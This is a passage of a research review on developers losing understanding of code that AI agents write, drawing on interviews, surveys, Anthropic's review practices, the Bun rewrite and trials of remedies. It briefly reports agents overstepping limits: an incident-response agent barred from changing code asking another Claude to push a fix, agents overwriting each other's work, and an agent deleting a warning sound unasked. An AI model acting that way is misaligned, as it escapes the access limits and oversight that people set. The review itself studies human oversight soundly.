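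The reported consequences include slower repairs. One author contrasted a ten-minute fix by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does. This 24-fold difference is larger than the 5- to 18-fold difference METR found between its maintainers and contractors, but it seems to be an illustration rather than a measurement. Other authors described engineers who avoid parts of a system they no longer trust, newcomers who cannot find a colleague to explain a decision, and work piling up on the few people who still know the system. *AI's impact on software engineers in 2026* (2026), a write-up of a survey of engineers, likewise reports that maintenance is falling to a shrinking number of people who still understand increasingly complex codebases.

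Tavantzis and colleagues suggest that a developer who no longer understands her system may accept more of the AI's decisions because she cannot judge them, and then understand the system even less. They inferred this loop from developers' accounts and say nobody has yet studied it systematically.

### Losing track of one's own project

Willison reports that adding features without reviewing the code worked surprisingly well, but that he no longer had a firm mental model of what his projects could do or how they worked. Each additional feature became harder to reason about, and eventually he could not decide with confidence where to take the projects next.

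Willison lost track of what his software did as well as how it did it, although he had asked for every feature himself. His experience suggests that choosing the tasks is not always enough for an overseer to remember what a system is for. However, these were personal projects on which he deliberately skipped review, so they are weak evidence about developers who read the diffs. He also wrote that month that he often had two or three projects running in parallel and felt mentally drained after an hour or two, so divided attention may have contributed.

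A developer of reinsurance software, whose account appears with Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, used an agent on a production system that was already complicated and messy. The agent's reasons for its changes sounded sensible and the code looked good, but the developer later had to redo most of the work. The biggest change worked for one case and broke all the others. The developer saw this after taking the time to understand the logic properly, and felt embarrassed. The developer still spent that time, but after approving the changes instead of before. This is one unnamed person's account, and it doesn't show that the developer had once known the logic and forgotten it.

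Storey's first post describes a student team that could no longer make simple changes. The team is often cited alongside such accounts, but Storey, their teacher, made the diagnosis of cognitive debt. The students would have reported technical debt if they had filled out a questionnaire before she questioned them. Other developers who complain about messy code may also have cognitive debt without recognizing it. Now that the term is popular, a developer who has just read about cognitive debt may make the opposite mistake and blame it for trouble caused by bad code.

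### Accepting code that nobody can explain

For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people from 12 organisations between February and May 2026. All of them build agents for software engineering, 15 work at large technology companies, and 18 use such agents in their own daily work. Several said their teams could not keep up with the code. Their reports are more telling because, as Lyu and colleagues warn, people who build these tools may describe them too favourably.

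One participant had not written a line of code in six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines, or nearly 800 per working day. The same person described running the code and moving on if it worked, then later wanting to restructure it and having "no way to begin". Another said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up on reading them. At an assumed ten lines a minute, a reviewer would need more than 33 hours to read 20,000 lines, which is most of a working week.

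The code could also be hard to read. Participants said that agents tend to add new logic on top of old logic instead of reorganising it. One participant found the same thousand lines in two places, next to a function that nothing used. The agent had not removed the old implementation, so both insiders and outsiders had to spend extra time understanding two versions.

Lyu and colleagues use "comprehension debt" to mean understanding that a team knowingly puts off. One participant knew there was "a landmine" in the AI-generated code but felt they had no choice but to keep moving. Many of the bloggers instead described a loss of understanding that nobody notices. Both can happen to the same developer. She may know that she skimmed the refunds module, but not that a bank's server or the nightly accounts job depends on the wait, so she can't tell how much she is putting off.

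Some teams do not learn the code even when something breaks. One participant said that people could not understand the code when a bug appeared, so they had an AI analyse and fix the bug, then ran regression tests, which check that existing features still work. In a follow-up survey of 80 people who build such agents, only 54% rated this approach effective, the lowest share for any of the 12 practices in the study. A developer who hands every bug to an agent also loses much of the benefit of learning old code. In the simple model of knowledge gained and lost, that learning, which can come from tracing bugs, raised the share of the codebase a developer knew from 26% to 42%.

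When agents keep asking for confirmation, people may start to click through without thinking, as they do with cookie banners. Van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls (2026) suggest this in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* and call it "fly-by approval". The idea is plausible, but it is their interpretation of a 90-minute discussion they held with 22 practitioners and academics at a software conference in July 2026, not something they observed. Of the 18 participants who filled in a questionnaire, 12 held academic positions and only 6 used AI at least daily, so the group had limited experience of running agents all day.

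*Skills for the future software profession* reports a similar view from two roundtables in Singapore and New York, each with roughly 30 to 40 people from universities and companies. Participants observed that developers increasingly accept AI-generated code with little scrutiny. Managing cognitive debt was one of the set topics, so its mention is not independent evidence that the problem is widespread.

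Diaries that students write for a course are less affected by who chooses to speak than accounts published by people with a view on AI. In *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, Ahmad (2026) analysed 621 such diary entries by 207 students at Karlstad University in Sweden. The students worked in teams of four to six for eight weeks on an application for tracking mood and physical activity, and could use AI however they liked. The entries did not count towards their grades.

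Ahmad found four ways in which students' understanding fell behind their code. Some accepted code without understanding it. Some got suggestions that did not fit the project, because the chat could not see it, and lacked the knowledge to adapt them. Others gradually stopped reading documentation and working through errors themselves, and some could not tell when the AI was wrong. The problems often appeared in a later two-week stage of the project, when somebody had to change the code. At that stage, one student found even the simplest syntax hard to understand. Ahmad does not say how many students fell into each pattern, so the argument may depend largely on a few vivid entries.

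These students mostly used chat assistants. One saw a benefit in often having to "puzzle" the AI's code into the codebase, which the student said would be hard without understanding it. Someone who pastes code from a chat has to find where it belongs and match its names and data types to the rest of the program, while a coding agent does this itself. The students' diaries may therefore understate how much agents reduce developers' understanding of the code, although these students were beginners who would have found some of it hard anyway.

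### Developers who report no loss, or a gain

Some developers know less about the code and do not see this as a problem. One participant in the discussion led by van Heesch and colleagues thought developers could remain responsible for a component without knowing its internals, as long as it was well contained and its behaviour could be measured from outside. Several others thought of AI as a subcontractor. A company that outsources its software usually judges the result without knowing the code. On this view, the overseer can do her job even though she has become an outsider to the code.

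Another participant would accept something they didn't fully understand if a mistake could do only limited damage. This is a sensible rule, but estimating the damage takes some familiarity with the system. The developer with the billing system might assume that a shorter wait in the refunds module could do little harm, but she can't be sure unless she knows what depends on it. The rule works better when the team has built firm boundaries between modules, though somebody still has to know that those boundaries hold.

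Two of the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed saw agents as the latest of many steps away from the machine. One had worked in software for 44 years and said that only the choice of abstractions, languages and tools had changed. The other recalled that programmers once distrusted compilers and checked the machine code, until most of them stopped looking at it. This participant expected teams to stop preserving code and regenerate it for each new version. If teams could do this reliably, they would have little reason to know the current version. But a team that keeps extending the same agent-written code has to change code it has not read, whereas programmers who rely on compilers rarely have to change the machine code.

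Other people reported learning from AI. Some of Ahmad's students asked it to explain code or used it to find mistakes in their own. One rewrote the AI's code and made sure to understand it before using it, and another found built-in functions they would otherwise have missed. Several participants in the software conference discussion said that working with AI had made them better at specifying what they wanted, because vague instructions led to wrong results. Some had also used it to reconstruct the architecture of old systems. AI may well leave a team more familiar with an inherited system that nobody understood, but this differs from the case where a team knew its system and then left the work to agents.

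Published accounts probably underrepresent developers who gained understanding. A developer who understands her code has little reason to write about it, and a search for "lack of understanding" would be unlikely to find her account if she did.

### Surveys across companies

Companies with something to sell have paid for most of the surveys that touch on this problem. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports the most relevant figure, from a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The publication LeadDev ran the survey, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it.

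The other 74% may still understand the code, because they include anyone who was fairly confident but not "very confident". The question's comparison is useful because reviewers never fully understood their colleagues' changes either. Half of the respondents said that the number of pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, so some of the lower confidence may come from having less time for each change rather than from the way AI writes code. 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that the same agents wrote, which could leave even fewer people with a reason to read it.

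An October 2026 survey by the research firm Coleman Parkes similarly found that agents had sped up the writing of code but moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining it (InfoQ, *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*, 2026). Undo, which sponsored the survey, makes tools that record a program as it runs so that engineers can replay exactly what happened (Deslandes, *AI ate the easy bugs. Undo's CTO isn't worried*, 2026). The company benefits if its customers believe that debugging is now the hard part, so the survey deserves less weight than one by somebody with no stake in the answer.

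*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report in which four in five organisations had experienced outages because of AI code. This figure is weak evidence about familiarity, because a team can understand its code well and still miss a fault, and code written by people causes outages too. As agents write more of the code, their code will also cause more of the outages, even if each line is no riskier than before. Evidence about familiarity would have to show that teams took longer to fix faults in code they had not written, or missed faults they would once have caught.

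Other surveys cover trust in AI-generated code, which is related to understanding it. LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 1,100 developers by the code verification firm Sonar. The developers estimated that AI generated 42% of the code they commit, and 96% of them did not fully trust such code. Trust is not a reliable measure of understanding, though, since knowing how a function works can make a developer distrust it, and she may trust a module because she has never looked inside it.

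One engineering leader surveyed for Augment Code's *State of AI Native Engineering 2026* (2026) named "not being familiar with newly written code" as a drawback of writing code quickly with AI. Augment Code sells coding agents, so it had no obvious reason to publicise the remark. In its survey, AI wrote more than half of the code in teams of up to ten engineers, compared with 37% in teams of 201 to 1,000. If that is typical, the smallest teams have some of the largest shares of AI-generated code and the fewest colleagues to ask about code someone doesn't know.

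As of early December 2026, no large survey without a commercial sponsor seems to have asked developers how well they know their own codebase. Such a survey would be better evidence than any of these sources.

### What people can know about their own understanding

Even a representative survey would depend on developers' ability to judge what they understand. One experiment gives some reason to trust that judgment, because the students who built a web game with an agent knew that they understood their code less well. But they were rating a small program they had finished minutes earlier. A developer asked about a large system has to judge parts she has not seen for months, and agents may have replaced some of them since.

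People can also be wrong about work they know well. In METR's first trial, experienced developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. They were judging their speed, not their understanding, but their error shows that feeling fluent can mislead even someone with five years on a project.

Developers should answer questions about particular events more reliably than questions about confidence. A developer probably knows whether she read a diff before approving it, whether she could begin a refactoring, and whether she traced the last bug herself or gave it to an agent. Lyu and colleagues asked for concrete incidents and failures to avoid idealised accounts. The account of the team that handed its bugs back to an AI is therefore better evidence than the 26% in the LeadDev survey, even though it covers only one team.

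Interviews and first-hand accounts also describe what developers do after they stop understanding their code, which experiments have not covered. Developers who at first know little about an agent's work could catch up over the following months, as people do with inherited code. Some developers in these accounts did go back and learn the logic, usually after something had gone wrong. Others put it off, kept adding features or let the agent do the repairs, with no obvious point at which they would catch up.

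## Records from organisations and repositories where agents write much of the code

Companies and code repositories record who wrote each change and who approved it. Unlike interviews, these records don't depend on how well developers judge their own understanding. Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures about its software, most of which its AI model Claude now writes. It sells the coding agent Claude Code and an AI code reviewer, so it benefits if customers believe both work well.

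### How much of the code agents write

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. People at Anthropic have given higher figures, but those count different things.

| Share written by Claude | What the figure covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| More than 80% | Lines merged into Anthropic's production code | May 2026 |
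| 90% or more | Anthropic's code including scripts and experiments, by its leaders' estimates | Up to mid-2026 |
| About 90% | The code of Claude Code itself | October 2026 |
| 100% | The platform engineering team's code, according to its head | October 2026 |

The 80% figure is probably a little low, because Anthropic's tracking has gaps and the remaining lines include code generated by other automatic tools. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* gave an earlier outside estimate that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across the company and about 90% in a minority of teams. The rest of the company seems to have moved towards that higher share since then.

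Anthropic's platform engineering team builds the company's core services and developer tools. Its head, Katelyn Lesse, told a conference in October that Claude wrote all of the team's code, as Yang Liang (2026) reported for the Chinese news site DoNews. Her engineers still design the systems and verify the results.

Statements from other developers are less precise. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported in January that engineers at OpenAI were also saying that AI wrote all of their code. These are individuals' claims about their own code, and the engineers may still read everything the AI writes.

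Anthropic also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warns that lines of code overstate productivity. But they are a better measure of how much there is to read. An engineer who reads for as many hours as before has only about an eighth as much time for each line.

### Who still reads the code at Anthropic

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). Most still supervised Claude closely, and more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to it. One engineer did some tasks by hand because Claude lacked the engineer's "intrinsic information" about the team's codebase, and explaining it would have taken too long.

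Of those surveyed, 42% used Claude every day to understand existing code. This could have made them more familiar with the codebase, or replaced knowledge they would otherwise have built up. One interviewee said that someone who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of code that turns out not to matter, but builds a model of the system along the way, and that "there's a lot less of that going on" when Claude goes straight to the problem. Other interviewees made sure they still fully understood what Claude was doing.

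Most of the worries in these interviews were about losing programming skill, and fewer were about becoming less familiar with a particular system. The answers were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to respond. The survey also predates the models that now write most of the code.

Some employees said they asked their colleagues fewer questions, and one sent 80–90% of questions to Claude. This has since become normal practice. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* says engineers used to ask whoever wrote the code, but now ask Claude first. That is reasonable when an agent wrote the code and there is no author to ask, though a colleague may know reasons for the code that nobody wrote down.

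People also began to read less of each other's code. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* acknowledged that reviewers skimmed many pull requests instead of reading them closely. The company responded by having agents do more of the reading. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026), by Qing Wang, Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, describes the process as of October. Claude first runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the diff. After the pull request opens, several agents search for bugs and others vote on what they find, while a separate review looks for security problems. A classifier then estimates how risky the change is and decides whether it needs approval from zero, one or two people.

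The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, so for many changes nobody but the person who asked for the code needs to look at it. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), some changes always need a person, including those to billing, to the program that installs updates and to the files that control automated checks. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. Under these rules, the developer with the billing system would still have to approve changes to her refunds module.

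Other parts of Anthropic work in a similar way. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code, and that some entire codebases have strict human approval processes. People also check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards risky ones. These checks can show whether the automated reviewers are reliable, but someone who checks an occasional change will learn little about the rest of the code.

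Limited review could still keep people familiar with the most important code. At Microsoft, reviewers' comments on a file became much more useful after they had reviewed it two or three times. If the same few people approve every change to the billing code, they may get to know it well. They would be less likely to know about a dependency elsewhere, such as a nightly accounts job that agents had changed without human approval.

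The number of changes makes it hard to go back to reading every one. Anthropic's main shared repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, went from about 2,500 changes a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. Spending two minutes on each of 30,000 changes would take 1,000 hours a day, or the full eight-hour workday of 125 people. Many of the changes may be trivial, but somebody would have to look at them to know which.

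Wang and colleagues say that code review both finds faults and builds a shared understanding of the codebase, though their article is mainly about finding faults. Osmani had written in *Agentic Code Review* (June 2026) that teams used to absorb how a system fit together as a side effect of reading each other's diffs. Agents can take over the search for faults, but people do not gain this understanding from diffs that only agents read.

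InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. The headline's claim that nobody needs one goes further. Before agents were common, Majors had already said that nobody keeps a complete mental model of any large system. The important question is whether somebody at Anthropic still knows each part, and approval records can't show that.

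Overseers may not always choose the tasks either. O'Reilly tells of a product head at Anthropic who was about to work on a problem a user had reported. A colleague had set up a scheduled task in which Claude looked for reports left unanswered for 24 hours and opened a pull request for each. She learned of this only when her own Claude found that the colleague's had already made the change. An overseer seemed to have one advantage over an outside reviewer in knowing what a module is for, but she can lose it if agents take on work she never asked for.

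### Results without close reading

Anthropic's published results have not worsened as people read less of the code. From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code's repository more than doubled, while the share that the team later reverted, or undid, fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the revert rate had fallen by exactly 40%, the total number of reverts would have risen by a fifth. The revert rate would also exclude any faults the team fixed with a new change instead of undoing the old one.

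Low revert rates show that most changes work well enough to keep. They are a poor measure of familiarity, because a team can undo a recent change without understanding it. That becomes harder once later changes depend on the faulty one. Four months is also a short time for such problems to build up. In Naur's example, the damage to the compiler became apparent only after about ten years.

Clinton cites a similar report from Intercom, which makes customer service software and automatically approves 19% of its pull requests. The company doubled its deployments while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. Intercom is a less extreme case than Claude Code because most of its pull requests still do not get automatic approval.

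Automated review still misses serious bugs. The blogger paddo, who uses agents to review his own code, compared 51 cases in which a model from another company reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of them, the second model found a serious bug. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment request timed out. Paddo calls the numbers rough because he sometimes changed the code between the two reviews and 12 of the 29 cases came from a single pull request. The comparison doesn't show that finding the bugs required a person who knew the code, since another AI found them.

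### The Bun rewrite

Agents have also replaced entire codebases. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun runs and builds JavaScript software outside a web browser. Anthropic bought the project in December 2025 and uses it to package Claude Code.

According to BestHub's *Claude Rewrites 1 Million Bun Lines in 6 Days*, the agents worked from a 576-line guide with instructions to translate one file at a time, keep the original architecture and explain in a comment any code that used Rust's "unsafe" feature. At first, several agents shared a copy of the repository, and some ran commands that could discard or overwrite the others' unfinished work. Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid such commands, then divided the job between four copies of the repository with 16 agents each. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What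 can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that these 64 agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days.

Sumner at first saw a very high chance that the team would throw all of the code away, according to a quotation in Machine Herald (2026), a news site with machine-written articles. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced in July, he explained that he changed his mind when most of the tests began to pass and he saw how closely the Rust code matched the original. The work took 11 days, and the team merged it on 14 May. Some early reports gave six days and 960,000 lines, perhaps because they counted the code differently or stopped counting when the translation first worked.

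The pull request added more than a million lines. At ten lines a minute, one person would need about 1,667 hours to read them, or almost 42 forty-hour weeks. Sumner instead spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' workflows. He read their output for problems, and when he found one, he had Claude change the process that produced it. He relied heavily on a test suite for confidence in the code. The suite has a million assertions, each of which checks one expected result. The tests did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so they could check both versions. *Bun 1.4*, an unsigned article, lists two bots as the pull request's reviewers, one from CodeRabbit and one running Claude.

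The maintainers may still know the new version fairly well. The agents kept the file structure and architecture, so somebody who knew the Zig code should know where to find most things in the Rust code, and many of the reasons behind the original design still apply. Much of what Naur called the program's theory could therefore survive the translation. This doesn't apply to a module that agents built from scratch, because its developer has no earlier version to remember.

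The maintainers' knowledge of the Zig code may already have been out of date, though. When The Register asked how the rewrite would change their daily work, Sumner replied that "we haven't been typing code ourselves for many months now". If so, agents had also written parts of the original, and the maintainers had at most reviewed those parts.

The new version also contains details that the old one did not. Rust's compiler normally checks that a program uses memory safely, but it cannot fully check code inside a block marked "unsafe", so the programmer must make sure that code is safe. *Bun 1.4* counts 13,044 such blocks in roughly 682,000 lines, or about one every 52 lines. A close translation from Zig, which has no equivalent checks, could be expected to contain many. If the agents followed the guide and explained each block accurately, the reasons are at least on record, which reduces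 intent debt. A maintainer changing one of these blocks must still read the explanation and judge whether it is right.

Sumner's account explains why he trusted the new code to work, but nobody seems to have tested how well the maintainers know it. One test would be to have them find faults in the Rust version without an agent, and compare their times with those of skilled Rust programmers who are new to Bun.

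Lesse described a similar division of work in a migration of a large Anthropic codebase from Python to Rust. Her engineers designed the checks for correctness, and agents wrote the components and did much of the checking. Like the GeneXus developers, people who work this way may know what a system should do but not how it does it. This approach works best when an old version defines the right behaviour in detail. The refunds module has no such version, and a test suite would cover the bank's treatment of repeated attempts only if somebody thought to include it.

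### What repository records can show

Public repositories provide evidence from beyond a few companies. GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, received about one billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, according to *When AI builds itself*. A separate Anthropic analysis found that the share of GitHub projects with coding agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. These figures describe how much code people and agents produce, but researchers have to infer how much of it people understand from signs of review.

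One such trace is the time between opening and merging a pull request. Amplifying (2026), a website that tracks AI coding tools, examined 120 pull requests by Claude Code that public projects merged in July and August 2026. The median time was about 11 minutes for pull requests without a review and almost two and a half hours for those that a person had reviewed. Eleven minutes is too short for anyone to study a large change closely, but a developer working alone may have read the code in her editor before opening the pull request. Most of the longer time may have been spent waiting for a reviewer. Merge time therefore puts an upper limit on how long people looked at a change after it was submitted, but doesn't measure how much they understood.

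Review comments are also hard to interpret. Clinton reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% as the company came to trust its AI reviewer. The added comments came largely from agents, so the increase doesn't show that developers discussed their code more thoroughly. The number of review rounds can mislead in the same way. One Claude Code pull request went through more than 50 rounds overnight, and the team then limited automated review to three rounds, after which the author must rethink the change. Studies of agent-written pull requests need to separate comments posted by people from those posted by bots, though even a person may paste in a comment that an agent wrote.

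Tests that accompany a change can record part of its purpose. In Amplifying's sample, 47.5% of the pull requests changed at least one test file, though the true share may be slightly higher because Amplifying could not see every file in four large pull requests. If an agent wrote a test that requires a ten-minute wait before retrying a refund, a later developer would at least learn that a person or the agent had treated the number as important. But the test may only repeat what the code does, without explaining why the wait is ten minutes.

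Duplicated code makes a system harder to learn, but even a lot of it does not show whether the developers know about the copies, because a team could remember exactly where they are.

Refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, can make a codebase easier for newcomers to learn, but people who knew the old arrangement have to learn the new one unless they did the reorganising themselves. In the August 2025 data, about 9% of Claude Code tasks at Anthropic were small improvements that people would typically have put off, and some of these were refactoring. In the simple model of knowledge gained and lost, refactoring raises c, the share of the code that is new each quarter. A measure of code quality would show the improvement but not the existing developers' loss of familiarity.

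Many of the figures on duplication and code quality come from firms that sell code analysis, which benefit when companies worry about either. Independent counts would avoid this conflict of interest but would still measure the code, not how well developers know it. METR's review of 296 pull requests came closer to measuring familiarity because active maintainers judged the code. A repository study could also involve developers, by asking them about changes they had approved a month earlier and comparing their answers with those of developers from other projects.

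### Incidents

As of early December 2026, no public incident seems to show convincingly that staff were slow to repair a fault in agent-written code because none of them knew the code. Investigators would have to rule out other reasons for the delay, such as missing logs or a fault that would have puzzled the original author as well. If lost familiarity were causing serious harm, some of that harm should appear when software fails.

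*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, contains the closest evidence, a remark by one of the company's employees. The employee said that on some days "everything breaks and I don't understand why", and that they then realised they had no idea what they had been doing. The remark describes the expected problem well but doesn't include a specific failure, its cause or the time taken to repair it.

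In a contrasting case from the same publication, an engineer did not need to know a system well to get it repaired. A routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of the company's training jobs. The engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days. Somebody who already knew that option might have been faster still.

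Other failures involving agents have different causes. After a model upgrade, Anthropic's incident response agent, which was not allowed to change code, asked another Claude on Slack to push a fix. A person stopped this at a review step. It was a failure of access controls, which Anthropic then tightened, and would have been one however well engineers knew the code. Anthropic also found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. That finding concerns faults that people overlooked before release, not slow repairs afterwards. The surveys in which companies report outages from AI-generated code don't separate these causes.

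Given how much agent-written code companies now run, the lack of documented cases is modest evidence that severe ones are not yet common. The evidence would be stronger if companies routinely published how they repaired their software, but many never explain a delay in public. A team that undoes a faulty change within minutes also never has to find out that nobody understood it. At Anthropic, Claude also traces the fault after an alert and writes the report. Unless the company asks for it, such a report may describe the bug accurately but omit the fact that no engineer could have found it.

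## Attempts to keep, restore or replace human understanding

Developers who worry about losing familiarity with their code have proposed many remedies, but researchers have tested few of them. Most would make agents wait for people. Newer tools use AI to explain code after it is written. Some engineers think people can stop trying to understand the code.

### Making agents wait for people

In *Cognitive debt*, Storey proposes that at least one person on the team should fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships. She also suggests that teams write down why they made a change and meet regularly to rebuild a shared understanding of the system. She accepts that this means slowing down.

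Practitioners suggest similar rules in the accounts that Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed. One never generates more code than they can review in a sitting. Another writes the function signatures, data types and interfaces and lets the AI fill in the rest. The same practitioner wants especially strong human ownership of code that handles logins, payments, data deletion and database migrations, which would include the refunds module.

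Mario Zechner, who created the agent framework Pi, recommends limiting the code generated each day to what the developer can review. He also recommends writing a system's architecture and interfaces by hand. Willison, who quoted this advice in March 2026, agreed about the pace but was not convinced that writing by hand is the best remedy. The simple model of knowledge gained and lost gives his doubt some support, since a little more handwritten code raised familiarity only slightly. But architecture shapes the rest of the code, so it is probably the part most worth writing by hand.

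A limit like Zechner's could slow development a lot. At ten lines a minute, a developer who reads for two hours a day gets through 6,000 lines in a working week. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said a week's changes had reached 10,000 to 20,000 lines. A single reader could keep up only if the team cut that output by 40–70%.

One practitioner recommends typing in the agent's suggested code yourself, to build a mental model through "muscle memory". This probably doesn't work, since people who retyped the AI's code in the experiment with the Trio library scored about the same as people who pasted it.

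A more promising idea is a quarterly audit in which the team picks files that change often and that AI largely wrote, then tests whether two engineers can explain each one. This would show where familiarity is missing without slowing every change. Tavantzis and colleagues advise against using the results to judge individuals, because people would hide what they don't know. They also say researchers still need to evaluate whether such practices work in real settings.

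### A trial of compulsory explanations

One controlled study, *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026), has tested the rule that a person must explain a change before merging it. The 78 participants were students and recent graduates of coding courses. They knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with the React framework. They had 90 minutes to build a course enrolment website in React.

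A third of the participants worked without AI, a third could use an AI freely, and a third used the same AI with an "explanation gate", which blocked each sizeable piece of generated code until the participant had explained how it worked. A model from a different company judged the explanations and replied to weak ones with guiding questions. Participants needed 2.4 attempts on average to pass the gate.

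Sankaranarayanan then took away the AI and planted a fault in every program. A course would appear on the student's schedule but vanish when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to repair the fault.

| | No AI | AI | AI with compulsory explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes spent building | 88.4 | 48.2 | 64.6 |
| Average score of the finished website | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Participants who repaired the fault | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

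The explanations added about 16 minutes, or a third, to the building time, but participants still finished well before those without AI. The groups were small, so the true gain in repairs could plausibly be from about 14 to 63 percentage points, though even 14 points would be worthwhile.

The test was unusually favourable to the gate, however. The gate's standard question was how the code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the information the website keeps, such as a student's list of courses. The planted fault broke an update of this kind, so participants had already practised explaining the mechanism that failed. The benefit might have been smaller if the fault had been elsewhere. Participants also learned something about React from the guiding questions, and Sankaranarayanan can't rule out that the delay alone made them read more carefully.

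The repair followed immediately, so the trial doesn't show whether the understanding lasted. It also tested novices, and experienced developers may gain less from explaining code they can already understand. They may also avoid the effort, for instance by asking another AI to write the explanation. Of the participants who had to explain their code, 72% at first found the requirement annoying or an obstacle.

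A gate also can't provide a reason that nobody has. The developer with the billing system could pass by correctly explaining that the refunds module waits before retrying, without knowing why it waits as long as it does.

### Recording decisions

Written reasons might fill that gap. Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, tested a tool whose agent asks the developer about design choices before writing any code, such as whether authors should be able to see who reviewed their paper. The agent gives arguments on both sides, saves the developer's answers in a list she can edit, and writes tests for each answer.

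Fourteen programmers each added one feature to a conference management system with Aporia and another with Claude Code, in 25 minutes per feature. Both tools used the same model. The programmers then described the rules their program followed, without access to the code. On average, 4.7% of the rules they described after using Aporia contradicted the code, compared with 12.1% after using Claude Code. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let those users open the papers.

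A low score could mean that the developer knows the code better, or that the agent followed her decisions more faithfully, so she can describe the code correctly just by remembering what she asked for. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either would help an overseer, but in the second case she knows her own decisions and has to trust that the code matches them.

People also made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code. An agent that asks few questions makes many of these choices itself. If the agents had asked about the wait in the refunds module, the team would at least have a record that somebody chose it, though not the reason unless that person added a comment. The session lasted only 90 minutes, too short to show whether developers would keep a list of decisions accurate for a year.

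### Maps and explanations made by AI

Tools that restore understanding usually require less of the developer. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) built a coding interface with a live map of the project. An AI model divides the software into at most eight parts by function, draws arrows between parts that work together, and highlights the parts an agent has just changed.

Sixteen developers used an agent to make three successive changes to an open-source text formatting library, with 15 minutes for each. Half had the map and half had only a chat. All the changes passed every test. The developers then answered questions about the project, which they could still look at. Their median score on the features they had just built was only 6.0 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without.

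Participants with the map did better on how components relate to each other (a median of 7.5 out of 18, compared with 4.0 for those without it) and worse on where the code was (0.5 out of 5, compared with 2.0). The confidence intervals for both differences include zero. If the pattern is real, the gain matters more than the loss, because anyone can search for a function but must read several files to learn how parts fit together. But some participants may have looked up the answers about relationships, since the map shows them and was available during the test.

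Developers with only the chat typically took 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while those with the map hardly slowed down. This is the best sign that the map helped people carry knowledge forward, but Chou and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance, and it covers less than an hour of work. The tool also doesn't save its map between sessions. When a developer reopens the project, the model draws a new one and may give the parts different names, which would make the map hard to learn.

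Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rasoi*, ran a longer study on real projects. Twelve developers spent a week using maps that showed how an agent's edits had changed the structure of their own codebases. One noticed that the agent had deleted a warning sound while making an app "more robust". Another, who had asked the agent to split code into modules, saw no new ones on the map and suspected a problem before running the program, which turned out to be broken. A third used the map to refamiliarize themselves with a project after time away.

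Ten of the twelve agreed that the maps made them more confident in their understanding, while only two agreed that they trusted the agent more. Sahni and colleagues did not test that understanding and had no comparison group. The study shows that people can find surprises with such a map, but it does not show that they know their system better a month later.

Litt (2026), a design engineer at Notion, describes in *Understanding is the new bottleneck* how he has an agent write a document explaining each change. The document begins with background on the existing code, explains the idea behind the change, and then walks through the edits in a sensible order instead of alphabetically by file. It ends with a five-question quiz, because readers easily fool themselves into thinking they have understood. Litt doesn't send code to colleagues until he can pass it.

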